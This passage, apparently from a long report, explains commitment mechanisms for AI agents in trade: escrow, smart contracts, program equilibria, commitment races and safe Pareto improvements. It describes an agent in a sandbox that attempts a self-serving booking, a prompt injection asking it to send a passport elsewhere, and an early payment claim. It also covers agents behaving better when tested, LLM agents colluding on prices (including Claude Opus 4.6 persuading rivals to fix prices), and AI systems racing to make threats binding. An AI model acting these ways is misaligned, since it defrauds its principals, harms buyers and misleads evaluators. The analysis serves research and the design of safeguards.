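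The usual model and contract law can differ on when a party breaks its promise. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which a debtor that cancels before the condition is met ends the commitment, and only a later cancellation violates it. But the sensor deal binds both firms once it is accepted, so a buyer that announces before delivery that it won't pay has normally already broken the contract. An agent that followed the model without a suitable cancellation policy could put its principal in breach without recording a violation.

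Language models also make mistakes about who can release them from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models drop a promise to one person because a colleague told them to, while others carry out a promise even after the person they made it to has cancelled it. Having the agent keep a written ledger of its commitments stopped four of five models from carrying out cancelled promises, so a record outside the model is useful even when nobody is trying to cheat.

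### Five ways to back a promise

A record doesn't give the debtor a reason to perform. Several devices can provide a reason or prevent the debtor from breaking the promise, but each depends on somebody being able to observe something.

| Device | What somebody must observe | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Who promised what, and the breach, with proof that satisfies a judge | The claim costs more than it is worth, the contract doesn't cover what happened, or the defendant can't be found or can't pay |
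| Deposit or escrow | The breach or the delivery, as seen by whoever holds the money | The holder is dishonest or makes a mistake, or the sum is too small |
| Self-executing code | The event that triggers payment, as data the code can read | The data are false, the code has a bug, or the terms are not what the parties meant |
| Reputation | Past conduct, linked to an identity that is hard to replace | The debtor expects no more business, takes a new name or has changed its agent |
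| Disclosure of the agent's program | The program that will actually run | Nobody can predict its behaviour, or the principal replaces it after the inspection |

A deposit works like damages paid in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each firm could leave 2.5 with a third party that pays a lone defector's deposit to the victim. Cooperating is then the dominant strategy, even if the firms are in different countries and no court would hear the case. But the money is tied up until the deal is finished, which becomes expensive for a firm whose agents make hundreds of deals at once. If the seller holds the buyer's deposit itself, the buyer has to trust the seller to give it back.

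Reputation can make a promise credible without money up front, but only if the firms expect future business. Suppose the two firms expect another deal after each one with probability q, and that after any defection they never cooperate again. A firm that always cooperates gets 3 per deal, for an expected total of 3/(1 − q). One that defects now gets 5 and then 1 per deal, for a total of 5 + q/(1 − q). Cooperating is better when q is above one-half. That is plausible for a regular supplier, but not for two strangers whose agents have just found each other.

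The calculation also assumes that each firm sees what the other did. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which reviews the main devices, notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players. If a marketplace publishes ratings, a stranger's next customers can punish it for breaking a promise, so q becomes the chance of a deal with anybody. But the rating should belong to the firm rather than the agent, because a firm can delete an agent with a bad record and start another in seconds.

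### Escrow and self-executing contracts

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until delivery. This protects the buyer only as well as the third party can check the goods. If the buyer ordered 100 working sensors, a courier's scan shows that a box arrived, but not that the box contains them.

Self-executing code replaces the third party's decision with a program. A smart contract on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm controls, can hold the money and release it when a data feed reports delivery. The contract can still be legally valid, since UNCITRAL's article 6 covers terms in code. The buyer can't change its mind about paying, so the seller can rely on being paid when the agreed conditions are met, as long as the code can read them. This rigidity is a disadvantage when the deal is a mistake. If the seller's agent misplaces a decimal and offers the sensors at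 $1.10, the code completes the sale for $110, and the seller has to go to court to reverse it.

A smart contract also has little control over what an agent does elsewhere, such as booking a hotel or e-mailing a document. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system for such actions. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract allows the agent to commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model and a prompt that both parties chose when they signed. The agency's 300-euro payment is in escrow.

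The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which controls all its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract, whatever response comes back. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Finding a proof can be hard but checking one is easy, so the parties can leave the search to an agent they don't trust.

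In an illustrative session, an agent that puts its own provider's interests first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating yet. The rating turns out to be 5, and asking again gives the same answer. Later, an e-mail tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this too, because no valid proof exists for sending the passport there, so it doesn't need to detect the prompt injection. The agent then tries to claim its payment before the visa is granted, but fails. Once the visa is granted and all three nights are booked, the agent can prove that the job is done, and the agency gets its 300 euros without needing the family's approval.

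Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract's constraints hold at every moment even if the agent is hostile, and formalized the system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The family still has to trust the Airlock's software, although the parties can verify which version is running through a technique called remote attestation. The family also has to trust the descriptions of what each tool does and the model that rates the hotels, which might give an 8 to a hotel with fake photos.

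The system is better at preventing forbidden actions than at getting the work done. If the agent gives up halfway, the family gets back the 300 euros after 30 days, but it has no holiday and may still owe money for the hotels the agent booked. A deposit from the agency would help with that. Ciliberto and colleagues also develop the system for one agent under one contract, whereas in the sensor deal each side wants its promise to depend on the other's.

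### Programs that read each other

Someone who says "I will cooperate if you will" makes a conditional commitment. If both sides say it, the outcome is unclear, because each is waiting for the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave such promises a definite meaning. Each player submits a program to a computer, and each program can read the other's text before choosing its player's action.

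A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs. In other words, it is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma is short:

```
IF my program = the other program
THEN cooperate
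ELSE defect
```

If the buyer and the seller both submit this program, the texts match, both cooperate and each gets 3. If the buyer switches to a program that always defects, the texts no longer match, so the seller's program also defects and the buyer gets 1. The seller's program defects against any other program too, so the buyer can get at most 1 by switching and has no reason to do so. The firms cooperate even though they play only once and no court is involved. Neither program has to wait for the other to act, because each reacts to the other's text rather than its action.

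The result holds only if the computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted, and every program stops and produces an action. The players also have to choose the cooperative equilibrium, because two programs that always defect are an equilibrium too.

Tennenholtz generalized the result in a folk theorem, a proof that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. It covers any outcome the players can produce by randomizing independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1. So readable programs can also sustain an unfair outcome, such as one where the seller always cooperates and the buyer cooperates half the time, which gives the buyer 4 and the seller 1.5.

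### Replacing the exact match

Exact matching is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a tiny irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two such programs defect against each other. Agents from different suppliers would almost never match. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable partners, but a person would have to work out in advance who belongs on it.

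A more natural idea is to run the other program and see what it does. But if both programs do this, the buyer's program runs the seller's, which runs the buyer's, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it.

Suppose the probability is 5% and both firms use such a program. The buyer's program usually runs a copy of the seller's, which usually runs a copy of the buyer's, and so on. Each copy has a 5% chance of cooperating without running another, so the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. The last copy cooperates, so the copy that ran it does too, and so on back up the chain, until both firms' actual programs cooperate. A firm that always defects gets 5 in one case out of 20 and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, well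 below the 3 it could have had. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

This program responds only to how its partner acts, however the partner's code is written. But it has to be able to run the partner, and the partner must behave the same way in the simulation as in the real deal. It also has trouble with three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that if each program simulates two others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. Simulating one partner at random avoids this, but if that partner defects, it may only be punishing someone else, so the program can't determine which player to punish.

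Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop simulating one another. With this shared sequence, they prove a folk theorem for any number of players, provided each gets strictly more than its minimum. Without it, simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's programs can. A marketplace could easily publish such a sequence, but participants must not be able to predict or influence it.

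Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.

Löb's theorem is about formal systems that can prove things about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if statement S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S has a proof, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates and therefore cooperates, which makes S true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

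FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the formal system proves only true statements. The two programs can be written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues see it as a flaw that FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could get 5 by defecting. Before it cooperates, their PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against the unconditional cooperator, which is an improvement for the person PrudentBot acts for but not for the person the cooperator acts for.

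The original FairBot can search for proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs that search only for proofs up to a length limit, if that limit is high enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) concludes that simulation-based and proof-based programs can cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma.

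Small changes to a program can still have surprising effects. FairBot with a limited search is also known as DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, left open what happens when the two meet. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem for a specific proof system and checked the answer in Lean. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length, so a firm that chose CupodBot because it seemed friendlier would be exploited every time it dealt with DupocBot.

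### The commitment folk theorem

Computer programs are only one kind of conditional commitment. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) studies commitment devices in general, including lawyers, price guarantees and contracts. In one example, each member of a divorcing couple can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, much as Tennenholtz's matching program cooperates only with a copy of itself. If the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, both hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium.

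The model requires each device to respond to the other device, not to the resulting action. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the reason with two shops that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. If the promises refer to final prices, no pair of prices can satisfy both, since each would have to be $50 below the other. If they refer to advertised prices instead, both shops charge $450. Two AI agents that each promised to beat the other's final offer would need the same correction.

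Kalai and colleagues prove that every finite two-player game has a set of voluntary commitment devices whose equilibria include every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. "Voluntary" means that either player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

This goes further than Tennenholtz's result because the players can randomize together. Suppose two firms can each fight for a contract or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. The best equal outcome is to toss a coin for the contract, which gives each firm 5 on average. If their programs randomize separately, sometimes both firms fight and sometimes both give way, so the best equal outcome is only 3.125 each on average.

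The devices replace the coin with a lottery that neither firm can rig. Each device specifies the agreed plan, a random number between 0 and 1 and a fallback action. If both devices specify the same plan, they add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. A result below 0.5 could mean the first firm gets the contract. As long as one firm chooses its number at random, the other can't improve its chances by picking a particular number. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback, which holds the other firm to its minimum.

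Kalai and colleagues present the devices as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones would be natural in practice. The theorem assumes that both players know the game and its payoffs, and that each device can respond to the one the other player chose. They discuss an argument that secretly hiring an agent can't change the outcome because the other side has nothing to respond to, though this depends on which equilibria one allows. The theorem extends to more than two players if those who punish a defector can coordinate. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends this work to players with private information, but its devices are also abstract.

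The theorem also allows a huge number of equilibria, and the players have to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller happen to sign the same one. People solve this by talking first, even though the talk isn't binding. AI agents that use language can do this much more easily than the trading programs in *Quoine*, which could only post prices.

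### Can a language model be a readable program?

Program equilibrium requires a program that others can read, that determines what the agent will do, and that nobody can secretly replace. For a language-model agent, the two obvious candidates are the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and the prompt (the model's instructions for a particular deal). Cooper and colleagues suggest that prompts could serve as the programs, with the models interpreting them.

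Exact matching is technically possible. Two firms that use the same open-weight model could compare hashes of the weights, the prompt and the settings, and use remote attestation to check that these are the ones running. But a match would only show that the agents are the same. Tennenholtz's program has a fixed rule to cooperate when it finds a match, whereas two identical language models may both defect, or one may cooperate while the other defects because their outputs are sampled at random.

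Anyone can read a large neural network's weights, but Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what the network will do. Duclaux and colleagues likewise acknowledge a gap between their small programs and language models. They hope that research on the inner workings of models will identify features that other agents can reason about.

That leaves simulation, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The seller could run the buyer's agent through the deal many times and count how often it pays. If it pays in all 100 runs, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which is probably good enough for sensors. The larger difficulty is access, because companies that sell their best models through an online service don't hand over the weights. The seller would therefore depend on the provider to run the test honestly. The agent might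 also recognize the test and behave better than it would in a real deal.

Duclaux and colleagues show that such partial information is useless when each player can always change what its program does in the real interaction without changing what the other side observes. Program equilibria in which nobody randomizes then produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game, so both sides defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing an agent on a known set of cases has this weakness, because the agent can behave well in those cases and differently in all others.

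Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if it reveals something about behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a population of eight simple programs that received only a signal about who their opponent was, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty the signal removed. When programs needed to be 80% confident before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency level of 0.47, while at 0.48 every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. The exact threshold depends on the programs and the kind of signal, so it is weak evidence about real agents. But if real agents behave at all similarly, a small improvement in what they can verify about each other might greatly affect whether they cooperate.

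A prompt is much easier to read than weights, but it isn't a complete program. The same prompt can lead to different behaviour in another model, and the principal can add a message after the other side has read the prompt. Disclosing the prompt would also weaken the manufacturer's bargaining position by revealing its $12 limit to the seller. An agent that reads another firm's prompt is also exposed to prompt injection. Tests of language models in games where players can read each other's code have found both cooperation and deception, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

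Keeping the promise out of the language model is probably more practical. The manufacturer could wrap its agent in a short deterministic program that locks $1,100 in escrow as soon as both sides accept, and releases it only on delivery or after a deadline. The seller can read the program and verify that it is running without seeing the prompt or predicting what the model will write. The model can still bargain, and the maximum price stays secret. The Airlock follows the same principle, since its guarantees don't depend on which agent is inside it.

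## When binding commitments make outcomes worse

The devices that make a promise credible can also make a threat credible. The manufacturer's agent can make the trade possible by locking $1,100 in escrow, so that the seller can count on payment. It could also lock up a sum that the manufacturer forfeits if it pays more than $10 a sensor, but that would only help the manufacturer get a larger share of the gains from the trade.

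*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains how such a forfeit works. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Once the seller knows about the bet, she must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. A buyer's representative gets the same result if he can pay at most $16,000 and the board that set the limit can't meet again for months. An AI agent can easily be in the same position, because the manufacturer's owner can set a limit and go to bed, leaving the seller nobody to persuade. The Agent Payments Protocol normally hides the spending cap from the seller, but a buyer that wanted to bargain hard could reveal it.

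Some threats commit a party to an act that would hurt both sides, such as a ruinous price war. Schelling points out that whoever makes such a threat never wants to carry it out. If the threat fails, both sides would like to undo the commitment, though they may disagree about how. People can often find an excuse to back down, but a smart contract will carry out the threat unless somebody wrote in a way to stop it.

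Schelling also imagines a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer final. Whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other side can only take it or leave it. But if the two sides bargain by post and their letters cross, both are bound to incompatible offers and there is no sale. Schelling thought it remarkable that real people and nations had no simple, universal way to bind themselves like this, something self-executing code comes close to providing.

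### A bargaining game

Suppose the sensors are worth $14 each to the manufacturer and cost the seller $8. At a price of $11, each firm gains $3 per sensor. The seller can commit to charging at least $12, or the buyer to paying at most $10. If only one firm commits, it gains $4. The other gives in and gains $1, because the delay costs it $1 of the $2 it would have gained. If both commit, there is no sale. Each cell lists the buyer's gain first.

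| | Seller stays flexible | Seller commits to $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Buyer commits to $10 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm must choose before it sees what the other has done. If the seller commits with probability p, the buyer expects 4(1 − p) from committing and 3(1 − p) + p from staying flexible. Both equal 2 when p is one-half, and the same holds for the seller. In the symmetric equilibrium, therefore, each firm commits half the time, so a quarter of the time both commit and they lose the sale. Each expects 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither committed.

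Both firms would be better off if neither could make these commitments, but neither would unilaterally give up the ability. A buyer that did would get 1, because the seller would always commit. The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one firm always commits and the other always gives in. If commitments are visible, the firm that commits first gets 4, so each has a reason to commit quickly.

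A worse stalemate doesn't necessarily lower the average payoff. If a stalemate cost each firm 8 instead of nothing, each would commit only a tenth of the time and earn 2.8 on average. But this works only if both firms know how bad the stalemate would be. Competition also makes committing to a high price less effective. If another supplier sells the same sensors for $11, a seller that commits to $12 loses the customer.

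### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about what would happen if much more capable AI systems bargained like this. The argument concerns agents that judge every action purely by its expected consequences. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, whatever the history behind those threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns of the other's commitments. The order in which the agents learn about each other is what matters, and it may differ from chronological order. An agent may avoid thinking about its opponent, in case it discovers a commitment that it would then have to respect.

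Agents that commit early do so with less information. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. These are standard formulas for a fair division that can give different answers. Years later the systems meet, each counts the other's demand as bullying, and they end up at war.

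One objection is that an intelligent agent would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that each agent benefits from committing earlier, even though they would all benefit from learning more first. A second objection is that serious threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that software can bind itself by changing its own code, and that reputation may restrain it less. A third objection is that an agent that falls for "commit before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

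The essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued in April 2025 that an agent could escape a commitment race by refusing to simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in this proposal, leaving the narrower claim that it could stop slightly incompatible commitments from escalating into disaster.

Kokotajlo does not claim to be certain that commitment races are a big problem. The argument applies only weakly to today's purchasing agents, because their principals can still rewrite their instructions. A race between the principals seems more likely in the near term. If firms found that inflexible agents got better prices, they would make their agents inflexible, and more deals would fail.

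### Side payments that backfire

Contracts in which firms pay each other to behave well don't always solve this problem. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will contract their way to an efficient outcome, one that nobody could improve on without making somebody else worse off. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) tested this idea by letting players make binding offers before a game, of the form "if we end up doing x, I will pay you y". The outcome can be inefficient even when everyone knows the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and courts enforce every offer.

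In their main example, two firms can each contribute one unit to a shared facility at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each firm and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. A firm that contributes alone gets −1 while the other gets 4, and if neither contributes, both get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without side payments neither contributes.

Suppose each firm offers the other 2.1 for contributing. If both contribute, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. A firm that stopped contributing would get 4 − 2.1 = 1.9, so neither does. So far Coase is right. But firm A can do better by changing its offer. It promises firm B 1.1 if B contributes alone, and also promises B 3 whenever A itself contributes. With B's offer unchanged, the payoffs become:

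| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1.1, 2.9 | −1.9, 4.9 |
| A does not | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

By promising to pay if it contributes, A commits itself to not contributing, since that is now its better choice whatever B does. B's best response is to contribute alone, for a gain of 0.1. A's payoff rises from 2 to 2.9, but the total falls from 4 to 3. So the efficient pair of offers isn't an equilibrium, because each firm would rather use its offers to manipulate the other.

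Jackson and Wilkie found that side payments lead to efficiency in some games, including certain versions of price competition and shared resource use, but not in others, such as this one. Side payments can even remove efficient equilibria that a game would have without them. The results are more favourable with three or more players.

### Smart contracts that move first

With smart contracts, the order of commitments matters even more. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models a game as a tree of possible moves, and deploying a contract removes some of the player's own branches. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract. The first contract can also respond to the second, so the first player can punish the other for deploying a contract the first player doesn't want.

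*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with a game over a coin. One player has the coin and can keep it or hand it over. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. Normally the first player keeps the coin, because nobody would start a war over it. But if the second player first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin is handed over, the first player's best choice is to give it up.

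Landis and Schwartzbach call this a Stackelberg attack, after the economist who studied markets in which one firm commits before the others. They examined two published escrow mechanisms with the same purpose and found that only one resists such attacks. In the other, a seller can deploy a contract that forces the buyer to dispute delivery of goods that arrived, so the buyer loses its deposit. An escrow that looks safe on its own can therefore become unsafe once a participant adds another contract.

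Landis and Schwartzbach show that checking for this is computationally intractable in general, although an efficient method exists for two players who can see every move. An AI agent that meets an unfamiliar set of contracts may have no practical way to tell whether they expose it to an attack. However, a mechanism that is safe when a certain number of players can deploy contracts is also safe when fewer of them can.

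### Why the folk theorem reaches the opposite conclusion

These results are consistent with the commitment folk theorem, under which suitable devices can support full cooperation between two players. The theorem rests on different assumptions about what a commitment can respond to and who goes first.

| | What a commitment can respond to | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-line game | Nothing | Both at once | 2 each in the symmetric equilibrium, instead of 3 |
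| Side payments | What the players do, but not what they offer | Both at once | Sometimes inefficient |
| Smart contracts | The leader's can respond to the follower's | One after the other | The leader's favourite among the outcomes it can force |
| Folk theorem | The other player's device | Both at once | Many equilibria, good and bad |

In the hard-line game, a conditional device would restore the even split. Each firm could deploy a version of Tennenholtz's matching program that stays flexible against a copy of itself and otherwise takes the hard line. A firm that deployed anything else would get at most 1, so neither would switch. Firm A's manipulation in the side-payment example works only because B's offer can't change in response to A's new one. A firm whose program is already fixed when the other chooses can demand most of the gains.

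A marketplace could collect both sides' commitments before revealing either, and allow only programs that respond to each other. That would remove the advantage of going first, but the firms would still have to settle on one of many equilibria. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain that this is hard because whether a firm gains from an agreement depends on what would have happened without it, and each firm may expect, or claim to expect, that the other would have backed down.

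### Agreements that harm outsiders

The folk theorem covers only the players' gains, so their cooperation may harm everyone else. Suppose two sellers charge $12 a sensor and each promises to match any lower price. This promise can hurt buyers because it discourages price cuts. A seller that cuts its price to $11 gains no customers, because its rival's price drops automatically, and it earns less on each sale. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such clauses can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller.

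Strangers can also use smart contracts to collude. Landis and Schwartzbach describe earlier work on blockchain users, who normally pay a miner to include their transactions in the next block. The first user deploys a contract that gets that user's transaction included for free and pushes the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain at the miner's expense.

Pricing software may not need an explicit commitment to keep prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms compete on price in a simulated market. They could not communicate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price and typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other retaliated, and prices gradually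 returned to their earlier level. The learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made it doubtful that the result would carry over to real markets.

Language models remove much of that doubt about speed because they start with general knowledge of business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level when told to maximise long-run profit. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high the prices went. More recent agents have colluded openly. The testing company Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its competitors to fix prices while running a simulated vending-machine business.

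American antitrust law prohibits rivals from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally lets them charge similar prices independently. Agents that write to each other to fix prices leave evidence of an agreement, and a court could attribute that agreement to their principals. The law is harder to apply to algorithms that only track each other's prices. Enforcement has therefore concentrated on software that several competitors share. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' current private data to set rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

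In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software, where the software did not pool their confidential data and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. Neither the case nor the statute clearly covers separate agents that learn, without contact, to keep prices high.

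### Exit for a price

One remedy for dangerous commitments is a contract that either side can leave by paying a penalty fixed in advance. Sandholm and Lesser study such contracts in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). If the seller of the sensors later finds a customer who will pay much more, it can pay the penalty, and both seller and buyer may come out ahead. The drawback is that a firm that wants to leave may wait, hoping the other will leave first and pay. Even so, Sandholm and Lesser show that these contracts can leave both parties better off than fully binding ones and can make possible some deals that would otherwise not happen.

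A low exit penalty also weakens a hard line. If Schelling's house buyer stood to lose only $500 on the bet, paying $19,000 would still leave a gain of $500, so the seller could hold out. The penalty therefore has to be high enough to support promises and low enough to undermine hard lines. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma for the sensor deal, damages had to exceed 2 to deter a firm from cheating. In the hard-line game, a seller that concedes the even split gains 3, so it will concede if the exit penalty is below 3. If the two games used the same units, a penalty of 2.5 would deter cheating and still let the seller concede. With other numbers, no single penalty might work, and the parties would need to set separate penalties for breaking a commitment to perform a deal and for breaking a commitment to refuse one.

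### Conditional disclosure

Some stalemates happen because each side hides what it would accept. A seller whose cost is $8 doesn't want to reveal it, since the buyer could then insist on paying $8.50. Economists have proved that when buyers and sellers have private valuations, it may be impossible to guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

Verified disclosure can help, but the option to reveal everything isn't always enough. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* gives examples in which the players reach efficient outcomes only if disclosure can depend on the other side's commitment. For instance, the seller's program could reveal the audited cost only to a buyer's program that discloses its own valuation and is committed to splitting the gain equally. The cost has to be verifiable, or the seller would report a higher one.

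### Safe Pareto improvements

The other remedies require the parties to agree on what is fair or to accept some hard bargaining. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that leave everyone at least as well off however the original game would have gone, so the players don't have to agree on who would have backed down.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets a payoff of −9. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose to concede, although conceding produces the largest combined payoff.

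The drivers agree to play the game on paper first and let the result determine what they really do. If the first driver dares on paper and the second swerves, the second concedes in reality and receives a payment of 3, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both dare on paper, a lottery decides between a real crash and both swerving, which gives each −2 on average instead of −9. Every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Their incentives are unchanged, so they should play the paper game as they would the original, and no result is worse for either of them.

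Payments of this kind cannot safely improve the sensor firms' hard-line game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that no such improvement is possible when an outcome already produces the largest total and is neither firm's best nor worst result, as is true of the even split. Their other proposal, which brings in an outside investor, does work. The firms play the hard-line game on paper but always trade at $11 in reality, for a total gain of $6 per sensor. They then make payments so that each ends up with its paper result and the investor gets the surplus. The investor receives $6 if both firms committed on paper, $1 if one did and nothing if neither did. If each firm commits half the time, this is worth $2 on average. The firms can sell the right to the surplus for $2 and keep $1 each, which raises each firm's expected gain from $2 to $3.

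The scheme requires that the investor have no influence on the game and that the firms learn nothing from the sale price before they play. For 100 sensors, the legal and technical work would cost more than the gain. A payment network could spread the cost over many deals, but the firms would still have to agree on which improvement to use. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder, since payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

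Software that already bargains through readable programs could use a simpler form. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) adds a renegotiation step. If the two programs would otherwise reach a bad outcome, such as a stalemate, they switch to one that is better for both. For any given pair of original programs, this leaves neither side worse off. But the extra step could change which programs the firms choose. If every stalemate in the hard-line game turned into an even split, taking a hard line would become safe. A firm that had expected its opponent to back down would then get 3 instead of 4, so it might refuse to include the step.

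### Bargains that courts refuse to enforce

Contract law does not enforce some harmful commitments. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where free contracting fails, institutions should emerge that restrict which side contracts people can make. Several old legal rules restrict such contracts, whatever their original purpose.

The common-law rule against penalties can weaken useful promises, but it also limits the use of huge forfeits to back a hard bargaining position. Price-fixing agreements are unenforceable as well as illegal, so a cartel member can undercut the others without owing them damages. A contract made under duress is voidable. In the English case *Atlas Express v Kafco* (1989), a carrier had underestimated the size of its customer's cartons and refused to make deliveries unless the customer agreed to pay more. The customer, a small importer, needed the deliveries to supply a major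 retailer and had no realistic alternative. The court refused to enforce the higher price.

These rules do little about ordinary hard bargaining. A seller that refuses to go below $12 is not making an improper threat, even if it has made itself unable to accept less. A court would probably intervene if the seller had already agreed to $11 and then withheld the sensors until a desperate buyer paid $12.

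Code can enforce bargains that a court would reject. Two sellers of the same sensor could each lock $10,000 in a smart contract that gives one seller's deposit to the other if a public price feed shows the first selling below $12. This price-fixing would still be illegal, and a regulator could use the published code as evidence, but the sellers wouldn't need a court to enforce their agreement. A smart contract could also collect an extortionate penalty before any judge had seen it. The victim would then have to sue to recover the money, which may be impossible if the recipient is anonymous or abroad.

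Designers can give a court or an arbitrator the power to pause the code. That would protect victims of fraud and duress, but a seller relying on the escrow would have to trust whoever holds the power. A reasonable compromise is to limit the power, for example to a short freeze on proof of a filed claim, after which the code releases the money unless a court orders otherwise.

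## What experiments show about agents that make deals

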